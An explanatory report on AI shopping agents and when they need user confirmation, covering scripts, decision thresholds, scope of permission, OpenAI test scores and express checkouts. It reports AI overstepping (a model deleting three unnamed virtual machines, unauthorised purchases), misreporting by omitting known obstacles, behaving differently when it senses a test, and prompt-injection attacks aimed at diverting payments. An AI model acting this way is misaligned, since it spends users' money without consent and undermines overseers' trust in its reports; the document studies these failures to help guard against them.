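Unfamiliar languages and layouts make purchase clicks harder to recognize. A German price of "1.299 €" means about thirteen hundred euros, but an agent that reads the dot as a decimal point will take it for about €1.30. German shops often label the final button "Zahlungspflichtig bestellen", which means "order with an obligation to pay". That may be clearer than the English equivalent, but a checkpoint that looks for the words "Buy" and "Place order" would miss it. The poor scores on little-visited sites in *WebGuard* suggest that unusual layouts are a difficulty. Neither paper isolates the effect of language, because *SEAM* used only English and *WebGuard* doesn't report results by language.

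### Scripts that click several times

A script can place an order before the model has seen the total, as noted earlier. For the kettle, the important lines might be:

```
page.fill("#address", address)
page.click("text=Continue")
page.click("text=Place order")
```

The model writes all three lines while the address form is on screen. It may recognize that "Place order" spends money, but its input never includes the $12 warranty on the review page.

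A batch of ordinary clicks is less dangerous than a script. The model has to give screen coordinates for each click, and it can rarely predict where a button will be on a page it hasn't seen. A script can find the button by its label, so it works across several pages. It can also repeat steps, so a script that presses "Buy now" for each item on a shopping list would make a separate purchase each time.

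Scripts are also harder for outside software to stop. Google's safety system attaches its verdict to a single proposed action, so the developer's program can hold back that click. A program that receives a script gets a single request to run code. It could search the code for words like "order", but this wouldn't help if the last button is labeled "Continue". To stop the purchase reliably, the program would have to check each click inside the browser while the script runs.

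Asking the user for confirmation before the script starts doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's sample policy lets an agent combine several risky actions into one confirmation request if they are imminent and well defined, but not if they are unclear future steps. An order is surely unclear if the agent hasn't seen the total.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which lists "irreversibility blindness" among the ways these agents fail, recommends taking a new screenshot after every action and comparing it with what the agent expected. This would show the agent the warranty in time, but it would also lose most of the speed of scripts, and OpenAI says its models perform better when they can take several actions per turn. A reasonable compromise is to allow scripts for searching and filling the cart, then require single steps once checkout begins.

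One advantage of scripts is that they apply a price limit consistently, whereas *SEAM* found that a model can overlook one. A line of code that stops if the total is above $45 will do so every time, provided it reads the right number from the page.

### When is it worth asking?

An agent is rarely certain about a click, so it needs some way to decide how much doubt justifies a prompt. A simple rule from decision theory is to ask when

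*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is a purchase the user doesn't want, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the loss from stopping to ask. The left side is the average loss from going ahead without asking.

Suppose a prompt takes 30 seconds of the user's time, and the user values that time at $30 an hour. Then *c* is $0.25. If the possible loss is $31.43, the price of Fowler's eggs, asking is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.25 ÷ 31.43, or about 0.8%. The agent should ask even if it expects 99 out of 100 prompts to be unnecessary.

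It helps to split *p* into two parts: the chance that the click buys something, and the chance that the user wouldn't want the purchase. Suppose one purchase in 20 would be unwanted. With invented figures for the first part, the rule gives these answers:

| Button | Chance it buys | Chance of an unwanted purchase (*p*) | Average loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place order" | 100% | 5% | $1.57 | Yes |
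| "Continue", after a card form | 30% | 1.5% | $0.47 | Yes |
| "Continue", after an address form | 5% | 0.25% | $0.08 | No |

Under these assumptions, the agent should ask whenever the chance that a click buys something is above about 16%. An agent that asks only when a purchase is more likely than not will miss many cases where asking is worthwhile. The threshold falls as the price rises, to just over 1% for a $400 television. Under this rule, the agent would never ask about a $4 coffee, even when it is certain that the click will buy one. Operator's policy was stricter and required confirmation for every purchase.

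The rule assumes that the user will notice the mistake when asked. If users catch only half of the unwanted purchases, asking prevents only half the loss, and the threshold for the eggs doubles to 1.6%. The price is also a poor measure of the loss, which is smaller if the user can cancel the purchase in a minute and can be far larger if the agent types a card number into a fake shop.

The cost of asking the user varies, so a figure like $0.25 is a guess. Each prompt may make the user a little less careful with the next one, and if the user is away, a cheap fare may sell out while the agent waits. *Magentic-UI* found no reliable signal for when an agent should interrupt its user for help, and settled on an approach by trying the system out.

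The hardest problem is that the model estimating *p*, the probability that a click will spend money, may have misread the screen. If it wrongly predicts with high confidence that "Continue" leads to another form, *p* will be near zero and the agent will click. A rule that uses *p* to choose between acting and asking can't correct that error. This is a good reason to collect more evidence before applying the rule. Scrolling down to look for a total takes a few seconds and doesn't interrupt the user.

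The rule also counts only unwanted purchases as losses. Many people would object to an agent spending their money without permission, even if it bought the kettle they wanted. For them, the agent must first work out whether they have already agreed to the purchase.

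## When does an instruction count as permission to buy?

An agent can recognize that a click will place an order and still not ask for confirmation, because it believes, sometimes correctly, that the user has already agreed. "Buy this lamp for $20" is explicit permission. "I need a lamp for my desk" doesn't mention buying, so an agent that orders one has inferred permission. Most requests fall between these two.

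### What each request authorizes

A reasonable reading of five common requests might be:

| Request | May it buy? | Item | Price | Seller | Quantity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find me a desk lamp" | No | Any, to look at | None agreed | Any, to look at | None | None |
| "Put a desk lamp in my cart" | No | Agent's choice | None agreed | Agent's choice | One | None |
| "Get me a desk lamp" | Probably | Agent's choice | An ordinary price | Agent's choice | One | Soon |
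| "Buy me a desk lamp for under $25" | Yes | Agent's choice | Under $25, perhaps before delivery | Agent's choice | One | Now |
| "Buy this lamp from this shop for $20" | Yes | This lamp | $20, perhaps before delivery | This shop | One | Now |

"Get me" causes the most trouble, because people use it both to order a product and to ask for help choosing one. Someone who says "get me a lamp" probably expects a lamp to arrive, but someone who says "get me a flight to Denver" may want to see the times first. Mistaking an order for a search loses the user a minute, while the opposite mistake may leave them with a $300 ticket they hadn't decided to buy.

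Even the last request doesn't cover every case. If delivery costs $9, the user has agreed to pay $20 but not obviously $29. The permission also becomes less reliable over time. If the lamp sells out and returns a month later, the user may have bought one elsewhere.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) deals mostly with coding agents, but its grading rules carry over well to shopping. Under those rules, a question isn't authorization, however enthusiastic, so "Is that lamp still $20? I love it" doesn't permit an order. Approval of similar work earlier in the session doesn't count either, nor does approval the agent seeks after acting.

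OpenAI's guidance for developers treats only the user's own instructions as permission, so a web page or a pasted email can't authorize anything by itself. If a user pastes in a colleague's message asking for ten lamps, the user still has to say they want the lamps. OpenAI also wants the agent to get confirmation just before any purchase, even when the user has clearly told it to buy.

### How permission stretches during a task

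An agent can interpret a user's permission more broadly as a task goes on, even if the user adds nothing to it. A user might say, "Add a second one if you need to, I want to see whether delivery is free." That permits a change to the cart, but the agent may later take it as a sign that the user wants to order. Operator may have made this mistake after Fowler let it add eggs to check a total.

A change of seller can look harmless because the product is the same, but the new seller may deliver later or refuse returns. Whether a substitute is acceptable depends on the user. If the white lamp is out of stock, one user would happily take the black one, while another would rather buy nothing. Fees that appear near the end of the task are easy to accept because the agent has done nearly all the work by then, and paying them looks like part of finishing the job.

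Suppose the agent asks, "Order the desk lamp for $20?" and the user says yes. The agent returns to the shop and finds that the lamp has sold out.

| What happens | Added cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the lamp | | $20.00 |
| The agent finds the same lamp at another shop | $4.00 | $24.00 |
| The lamp comes without a bulb, so the agent adds one | $5.00 | $29.00 |
| The shop has preselected express delivery, and the agent leaves it | $9.00 | $38.00 |
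| The checkout adds 8% sales tax on the lamp and bulb | $2.32 | $40.32 |
| The last page adds a service fee | $3.00 | $43.32 |

The order now costs more than twice what the user approved. Each change is easy to defend, since the user presumably wanted a working lamp at home soon. No single change raises the running total by a third, so an agent that asked only about increases that large would never ask. If it instead compared each new total with the $20 the user approved, it would ask when the bulb brought the total to $29.

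Some users want extras, so an agent can't refuse them all. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip. The agent proposed several things nobody had requested, including $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 participants who decided on every action, 12 accepted the insurance and 11 accepted the lounge pass. An agent that assumed travelers want these extras and bought them would have been wrong about two times in three. Participants weren't spending real money, which may have made them more willing to say yes.

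### Allowed unless prohibited

When an instruction doesn't cover an action, the agent falls back on a default. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that misbehavior in coding work generally came from eagerness to finish combined with an overly permissive reading of instructions. The model assumed it could take any action the user hadn't explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

In one case, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and specified them by name. It couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

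This resembles an agent replacing a sold-out lamp with a different one. But OpenAI was describing coding work inside the company, and it reports that such behavior was rare, though more common than with the previous model. The finding is a good reason to test shopping agents for the same behavior, but it doesn't show that they have it.

Letting an agent buy anything the user hasn't forbidden would be expensive, because people who order a lamp don't think to forbid a warranty or a second lamp. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same observation about programmers, who rarely list what is off-limits. It treats the risk as one of authorization rather than capability, since an agent can complete the task and still do damage by taking steps the user never approved.

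### What happens when instructions are vague?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. For each of 286 tasks, they specified what the user had asked for and which actions fell outside it, then made both kinds of action available to the agent. Four models produced 6,864 runs, and in 19.2% of them the agent did something the user hadn't authorized. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to this rate.

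The researchers built a source of pressure into each task, such as an instruction that was vague about where to stop, an old instruction that no longer applied, or an outsider who made an extra step sound reasonable. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures like these led agents to exceed their permission in 23.5% of runs, compared with 17.6% for instructions planted by an attacker.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Asking may not explain the whole difference, because the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action agents proposed, which a real user might not do. In 313 runs the agent both asked and overstepped, and in 214 of those it first asked after overstepping. Only 34 of the tasks concerned e-commerce, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test browser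 agents, so the rate of overstepping for purchases in a browser could be quite different.

Asking the user questions seems to help agents least when the missing information is a constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed the goal, context or constraints in 48 command-line and workflow tasks. Unclear goals reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the researchers held agents to rules that had been deleted from the instructions. The researchers also estimate that most of the violations would still have happened if the agents' questions had been fully answered.

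None of these tasks involved shopping, but a similar problem can arise there. If a user forgets to say where to send the lamp, the agent has to ask, but if the user forgets to mention a $25 limit, the agent can finish the order without noticing that anything was missing.

Other researchers have tested clarifying questions in WebShop, a simulated online store. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, such as the color or size, and must ask a question when the rating reaches a threshold. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) pairs ambiguous requests with a simulated shopper who answers only the exact question asked, so an agent that asks about color learns nothing about size. Both methods help the agent find out which lamp the user wants, but the agent may still lack permission to order it.

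### How much should an agent ask?

Asking about every open point defeats the purpose of handing over the task. If the agent asks about the color, seller, bulb, delivery and total for the $20 lamp, the user could have bought it in less time. A participant interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." An OpenAI evaluation counts a request for confirmation as avoiding the task if the task was already clear and no policy required the agent to ask.

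On the other hand, an agent that infers consent moves the risk to the user. The product feels faster, and when a guess is wrong, the user pays for the item and has to send it back. (A later section covers who is legally responsible.)

Whether an instruction counts as permission to buy depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. The instructions for a shopping test in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tell the agent that each question uses up some of the shopper's patience and that a refused purchase uses up twice as much. If one question would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile only when a refusal is more likely than not. With real money at stake, the calculation in the previous section put that threshold at about 0.8% for a $31 order. An agent tuned to the test's penalties would ask far too rarely in a real shop.

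Most of this conflict goes away if the agent guesses only about things the user can still change for free. It can put the black lamp in the cart without asking, provided it points out the color before it orders. The user then answers one prompt instead of five.

### Changes between approval and order

A user approves a description of a purchase, but the shop charges for whatever is in the cart when the agent places the order. Even if the description was accurate at first, the agent may change the cart after the user replies, as it did with the lamp, or the shop may change the price. A mismatch is more likely when the agent works while the user is away, because a prompt sent at noon may not get an answer until the evening.

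A purchase can stop matching the user's instruction within a few seconds if the page changes between the agent's last look and its action. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on such changes. In one example, a ticket rose from $500 to $700 when the user's limit was $600. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change.

One remedy is to compare the order with what the user approved just before submitting it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system that records the recipient and amount the user approved, checks them against what the browser is about to send, and asks again if they differ. A shop order would need a more detailed record, because a different lamp from the same shop at the same price would pass that check. The check would also need to allow small differences, since few people want a second prompt because the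 price fell by a dollar.

### Approving a plan or the final order

In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's agent asks the user to approve a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach, and it needs new permission to depart from either. (Anthropic's permissions guide rules out purchases in any case.) A shopping agent that worked this way would need new permission to switch to another lamp shop, because that shop wouldn't be on the list, but it probably wouldn't need new permission to pay the service fee. Anthropic's newer panel has no plan, and in its manual mode the user approves individual actions or allows all actions on a website.

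Plans seem better at preventing mistakes than at helping people catch them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight was plan-based, but participants weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones they could see.

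If all approval is left to the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people correct agents' errors, either at the end of a task or at points along the way. Checking along the way reduced the average time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. For shopping, this supports an early check on what the user wants, as well as a confirmation at checkout.

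People also seem reluctant to give permission to spend in advance. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set standing rules for their agent, and 31 of them chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for spending money. An agent that treats an approved plan as permission to pay would be assuming a permission that most of these participants had declined to give. But asking later did not always prevent spending. When the travel insurance came up, 19 of the 31 participants in this group who received a prompt approved it.

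An expensive purchase should have both kinds of approval. At the start, the user can set a limit such as "up to $25, including delivery and tax", so the agent has less to guess. (Signed payment mandates, covered in a later section, can record such limits outside the agent.) At the end, the agent should list what has changed since the user last agreed. For the lamp, the prompt might read: "You approved $20. The total is now $43.32. The new shop charges $4 more, and I added a $5 bulb. Express delivery is $9, and tax and fees are $5.32." The user could then remove the bulb and choose slower delivery without rejecting the whole order.

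## How often do agents skip a confirmation in tests?

OpenAI has published failure rates of 0% to 38% for its agents in tests involving money. The low rates come from tests of whether the agent asks before a transaction, and the high ones come from workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to cause mistakes. The 38% rate is for a model that had no confirmation policy to follow. None of these rates measures how often an agent skips confirmation in ordinary shopping.

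### Scores from Operator to GPT-5.6

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it published confirmation recall scores for the agent and two versions of Operator. One test covered every kind of action that needs approval, and another covered only critical actions, including financial transactions. A year later, OpenAI published similar scores for seven newer models, which had the confirmation policy in their instructions.

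| Agent or model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, GPT-4o version | – | – | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | – | – | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
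| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The 2025 comparison has no separate transaction scores for Operator, though OpenAI had already reported a perfect one for the o3 version.

The general scores have barely changed since Operator. This may be partly because people can reasonably disagree about whether a calendar invitation or a short comment needs approval, whereas almost everyone would want to approve a purchase. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, which presumably means that the agent asked for confirmation but the test didn't record it. If half of the recorded failures were wrong, the true figure would be 95.5%. OpenAI doesn't give the fraction or say whether Operator's scores had the same problem, so the scores don't reliably show how the first three agents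 rank.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, scored 98% on transactions, while the older GPT-5.2 and the smaller Luna scored 100%. The difference could be chance. If two equally reliable models each attempted 100 purchases and missed two confirmations between them, both misses would fall on the same model about half the time, giving scores of 98% and 100%.

These scores also take no account of needless prompts, so an agent that asked before every click would get 100% throughout.

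### How much does a perfect score prove?

An agent that asks every time in a test may still skip the prompt occasionally. Suppose it skips a share *p* of all confirmations. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A common convention is to reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

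*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Misses in 1,000 purchases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A user who has watched an agent ask ten times in a row can't even rule out a miss rate of 25%.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of transactions behind any of these scores. The high-stakes message test, on which ChatGPT agent scored 99.9%, must have had at least 667 trials if the score is a simple percentage of them, because a single miss in a smaller test would have brought it down to 99.8% or lower. If the transaction test also had 667 trials and no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is about 0.45%, but that test may have been much smaller.

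Rounding can also hide misses. OpenAI gives the GPT-5 models' scores to two decimal places, so a score of 1.00 could be as low as 0.995, which would mean five skipped confirmations in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in agent tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attack on dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI ran dots 100 times and sent 166 malicious emails in each run to try to make them divert payments, forward mail or disclose private information. None of the 16,600 emails worked. The highest plausible success rate is 0.018% if each email counts as a trial, or 3% if each run does. The second figure is safer, because an agent that has just spotted one suspicious email will probably spot the next. Likewise, a purchase test that visits ten shops 100 times each is weak evidence about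 an eleventh shop.

Some of the samples are also small. When OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task, the dot adapted correctly in all 17 cases, but by the same method, the true failure rate could be as high as 16%.

### Harder tests for GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a different kind of test, which measures what the agent does rather than whether it asks for confirmation. The models worked in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe way to complete it. Such a task might involve renewing "the design software" at a company with two such subscriptions, where the safe way is to ask which one to renew.

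OpenAI ran the test with and without the confirmation policy. The rates of unauthorized transactions were:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 37% |

The policy made a large difference to the three older models. It made less difference to Astra, probably because Astra's training had already taught it much of the same caution. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. Sol's improvement is large enough to be convincing even with 50 tasks in each condition. Astra's smaller improvement could easily be due to chance with 200 tasks in each condition, though probably not with 1,000.

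The figures with the policy are the relevant ones for most users, because OpenAI supplies it by default. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says in a footnote that the setup without confirmations is an internal research configuration that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, don't experience. The 38% is still a useful warning for developers, who can write their own confirmation policies. A developer who replaced the default policy with a vague one might get a result between the two columns.

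Astra's advantage is much smaller with the policy. Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 5.6 times Astra's without the policy and 1.7 times with it. Terra, an older and cheaper model, did better with the policy than Astra did without it, so on this test a page of instructions helped about as much as a new generation of model.

The 38.0% must also be a share of only some of the tasks, presumably those where the agent could spend money or commit to a payment, because unintended outcomes of all kinds, including unauthorized transactions, occurred in only 18.8% of Sol's tasks without the policy.

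### Why the same model gets such different scores

GPT-5.6 Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions in one test but made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the other, even though it had the confirmation policy in both. The most likely reason is that the second test's ambiguous instructions made it easier for the agent to infer permission that the user hadn't given.

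The two tests also measure different things. Confirmation recall measures whether the agent asked before an action that needed approval, while the workplace test measures the outcome of a task. An agent could ask the user about renewing one subscription, get a yes and then renew a different one. That would count as a success for recall, even though the user never authorized the second renewal. An agent could also avoid an unauthorized transaction without asking, by not buying. OpenAI hasn't published its rules for scoring such cases.

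Longer tasks may also contribute. If a task involves four transactions and the agent has a 98% chance of asking before each one, its chance of skipping at least one prompt is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. That is close to Sol's 7.4%, but the match may be a coincidence, since the number of transactions in each task is unknown.

### From tests to ordinary shopping

OpenAI chose the workplace tasks because they were likely to go wrong, so 4.3% is almost certainly too high for everyday purchases with Astra. The transaction scores understate failures if the test purchases were clearer than those in real shops, but OpenAI doesn't describe the test purchases in enough detail to tell.

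Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases for its users, and 20 of them are as confusing as OpenAI's workplace tasks. At Sol's rate of 7.4%, one or two of those 20 would go through without permission. The other 980 matter more:

| Missed confirmations in ordinary purchases | Among 980 ordinary purchases | Among 20 confusing ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.6 | 1.5 | About 21 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | About 2 or 3 |

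The total number of skipped confirmations depends mainly on whether the agent asks before 98% or 99.9% of ordinary purchases. A test would need thousands of trials to measure that difference well. Hard tasks are better for finding out how an agent fails, because they produce enough failures to study.

OpenAI doesn't break down either set of results by type of checkout. An agent could score well overall and still do badly with saved cards or free trials, which later sections cover.

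### Agents that work for days

OpenAI tested dots on a harder version of the workplace tasks, keeping the cases most likely to cause trouble, and counted only severe failures. The overall failure rate was 0.84%, compared with 3.0% for Astra with the policy in the original test. Because the two tests counted failures differently, the lower rate doesn't show that dots are safer. OpenAI also wrote a confirmation policy specifically for dots and gave it higher priority than the one in Codex.

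Another OpenAI test is more worrying for agents that shop over a long period. It gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their permission often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. The total number of tasks rose by about 70%, from seven to twelve, while the flag rate more than doubled, so agents may become less careful about permission as a session goes on. The sample sizes are again missing, however.

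The violations included carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. OpenAI found no severe breaches, and its examples don't include purchases. A shopping agent could make a similar mistake if it treated approval for last week's groceries as approval for this week's.

### Results from other developers

OpenAI has also tested Anthropic's models on its internal benchmark for computer-use safety. The rates of unintended outcomes in OpenAI's announcement were:

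| Model | Developer | Unintended outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 22.0% |

The business edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too broadly and deleting data as examples of what the benchmark tests, so these scores aren't for purchases. The models ran without a confirmation policy, in a simpler setup than OpenAI's products use. Adding a reviewing classifier reduced Astra's rate to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%.

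OpenAI has an interest in the result, and it used the benchmark on Astra during training, when it could still act on what it found. But its own Sol came last, so the benchmark doesn't simply favor OpenAI's models. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Astra is more careful than Sol, and weaker evidence about Claude, because the models' tools and their developers' safeguards still differed.

Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI to test Astra using 1,810 selected attacks. The attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read, and some aimed to cause unauthorized financial transactions. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. An attacker doesn't get 15 attempts in most shopping trips, and the figures cover many harms besides spending money. They also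 measure how easily someone can hijack an agent, so they don't count confirmations that an agent misses on an honest website.

Microsoft's test of Fara-7B is closer to a test of confirmations, and the model stopped in time in 19 of 23 tasks. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 95%. Ranking Fara-7B below OpenAI's agents because of this result would be unfair, particularly because the tasks were different.

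### Do newer models do better?

The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI added in September has no matching table of unauthorized transactions. It reports improvements in other tests, such as respecting a reviewer's refusal, but those tests don't measure how often the models make unauthorized purchases.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. When shopping, such an agent might ask for approval without mentioning that it couldn't find the delivery charge, and this omission wouldn't lower its recall score.

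GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing that it was in a test. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had already shown such awareness in 8.83% of runs, compared with 2.56% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its test scores will make it look safer than it is in a real shop.

Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time. That may be too pessimistic for purchases, since some of the improvement seems to be real, at least in coding. On coding tasks where OpenAI found no sign of test awareness, GPT-6 Sol had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

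Data from actual use would be more convincing. OpenAI could publish the share of customer purchases that its agents completed without first getting confirmation. These purchases would involve the ordinary shops and saved cards that matter most, and there should be enough of them to tell a miss rate of 2% from one of 0.1%.

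## What do one-click and saved-card checkouts remove?

An express checkout uses stored card and address details and skips some or all of the usual checkout pages. Most express checkouts still show the total once before charging the customer, but they usually remove a step that the agent couldn't complete without the user, such as typing a card number. Some digital purchases also skip the total, so the first click is the commit step.

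### How the checkouts compare

The table assumes that the customer is already signed in to the shop, as a browser agent's user often is.

| Checkout | Screens showing the final total | Proof of identity | What commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no saved card | One, after a cart page with a subtotal | Card number and security code | "Place order" |
| Amazon Buy Now, physical goods | One pop-up or review page | Usually none | The order button on that screen |
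| Amazon, Kindle and other digital goods | None after the product page | Usually none | The first click |
| Shop Pay | One | Passkey or six-digit code when signing in to Shop Pay | "Complete purchase" |
| Apple Pay | One | Face, fingerprint or passcode every time | The user's approval on the device |
| Google Pay | Usually one | Fingerprint, face or PIN | Unlocking the device |
| PayPal | One or two | PayPal login, unless the browser remembers it | "Pay Now", or the shop's own button |
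| Chrome autofill | As in an ordinary checkout | Usually none | The shop's own button |
| "Reorder" in a delivery app | Usually one | Usually none | Usually the order button in the refilled cart |

The PayPal and delivery-app rows describe common arrangements, and individual shops and apps differ.

Amazon uses similar buttons for purchases that work differently. According to Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering*, customers can check the address and card in a pop-up or on a review screen before they place the order, but a single click completes Kindle and other digital purchases. An agent that has bought several kettles through the pop-up might press a similar button for an e-book, expecting to see the total first, and buy the book. Barnes & Noble uses a clearer label. According to its *About Instant Purchase*, "Instant Purchase" completes an e-book order in one step for signed-in customers with a saved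 card, and the shop doesn't offer it for printed books.

Shop Pay works across many Shopify stores. Shopify's *Check out with Shop Pay on an online store* explains that the button can appear on the product page, so an agent can skip the cart. The customer signs in with a passkey or a six-digit code sent to their phone, reviews the order and presses "Complete purchase". A code sent to the phone involves the user, but some customers can get it by email instead, where an agent with access to their inbox could read it. The customer then stays signed in with Shop on that store, so the agent may not need a code next time.

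Apple Pay is the hardest of these for an agent to complete alone. On an iPhone, the user double-clicks the side button and then authenticates with Face ID, according to Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID*. If the payment doesn't go through within 60 seconds, the user has to double-click again. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link between the button and a protected part of the device, designed so that even software with full control of the operating system can't fake the signal. An agent can open the payment sheet, even by mistaking the payment button for an ordinary one, but the user has to finish the purchase. Apple also accepts the device's passcode or password, so a user who wants this protection shouldn't give either to an agent.

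Google Pay always involves the user in a payment, but Chrome's autofill usually doesn't. With Google Pay, customers select it at the checkout and confirm by unlocking their device, according to *How to pay with Google Pay online*, a guide from the payment company Paytrail. Autofill enters a saved card into the shop's own form, and Google says it usually does this without further checks unless it detects something suspicious. Users can set Chrome to require a device unlock before it reveals the full card details, which is a good precaution for anyone who lets an agent use their browser.

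Each shop can choose whether the last button in PayPal's checkout completes the payment or returns the customer to the shop for a final review. An agent used to getting that review could mistake "Pay Now" for an intermediate step. "Reorder" is also ambiguous, since it normally refills a cart but could place the order.

### The card number as an accidental checkpoint

Operator handed control to the user to enter payment details. This protected card numbers, but it also gave users an unplanned checkpoint. An agent without the card number can't finish an ordinary checkout, even if it misjudges what the next click will do. The user has to come back and type the number, usually on a page that shows the shop and the price.

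A stored card removes the checkpoint of typing in the card number, as Fowler discovered when Operator bought his eggs through Instacart. Users often store a card without thinking about it, and Amazon automatically saves the card from a customer's first order as the default for Buy Now. If an agent orders from such a shop once a month for a year, the user types the card number only for the first purchase, and the other 11 depend on the agent asking for confirmation.

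A logged-in session has a similar effect. When a customer signs in, the shop stores a small file in the browser and uses it to recognize them on later visits. A browser agent uses the same file, so the shop treats its clicks as the customer's. The shop can't tell from a sign-in, perhaps weeks ago, whether the customer wants today's order.

Users can restore the accidental checkpoint by deleting saved cards from the shops an agent visits, or by giving the agent a separate browser profile with no saved cards. They then have to type 16 digits for each purchase, which is exactly the chore that express checkouts were meant to remove. (Spending caps, covered in a later section, are less of a nuisance.)

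### When the bank asks

The user's bank may stop a purchase even if neither the agent nor the shop does. Online shops use a system called 3-D Secure to let the bank that issued a card check the buyer. The shop sends details of the card and the payment to the bank, which either approves the payment in the background or asks the buyer to verify it, typically by entering a code or approving it in the bank's app.

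European law requires strong customer authentication for online payments by default. The customer must authenticate with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also ties each approval to a particular payment. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. If the final amount isn't known in advance, the customer approves a maximum.

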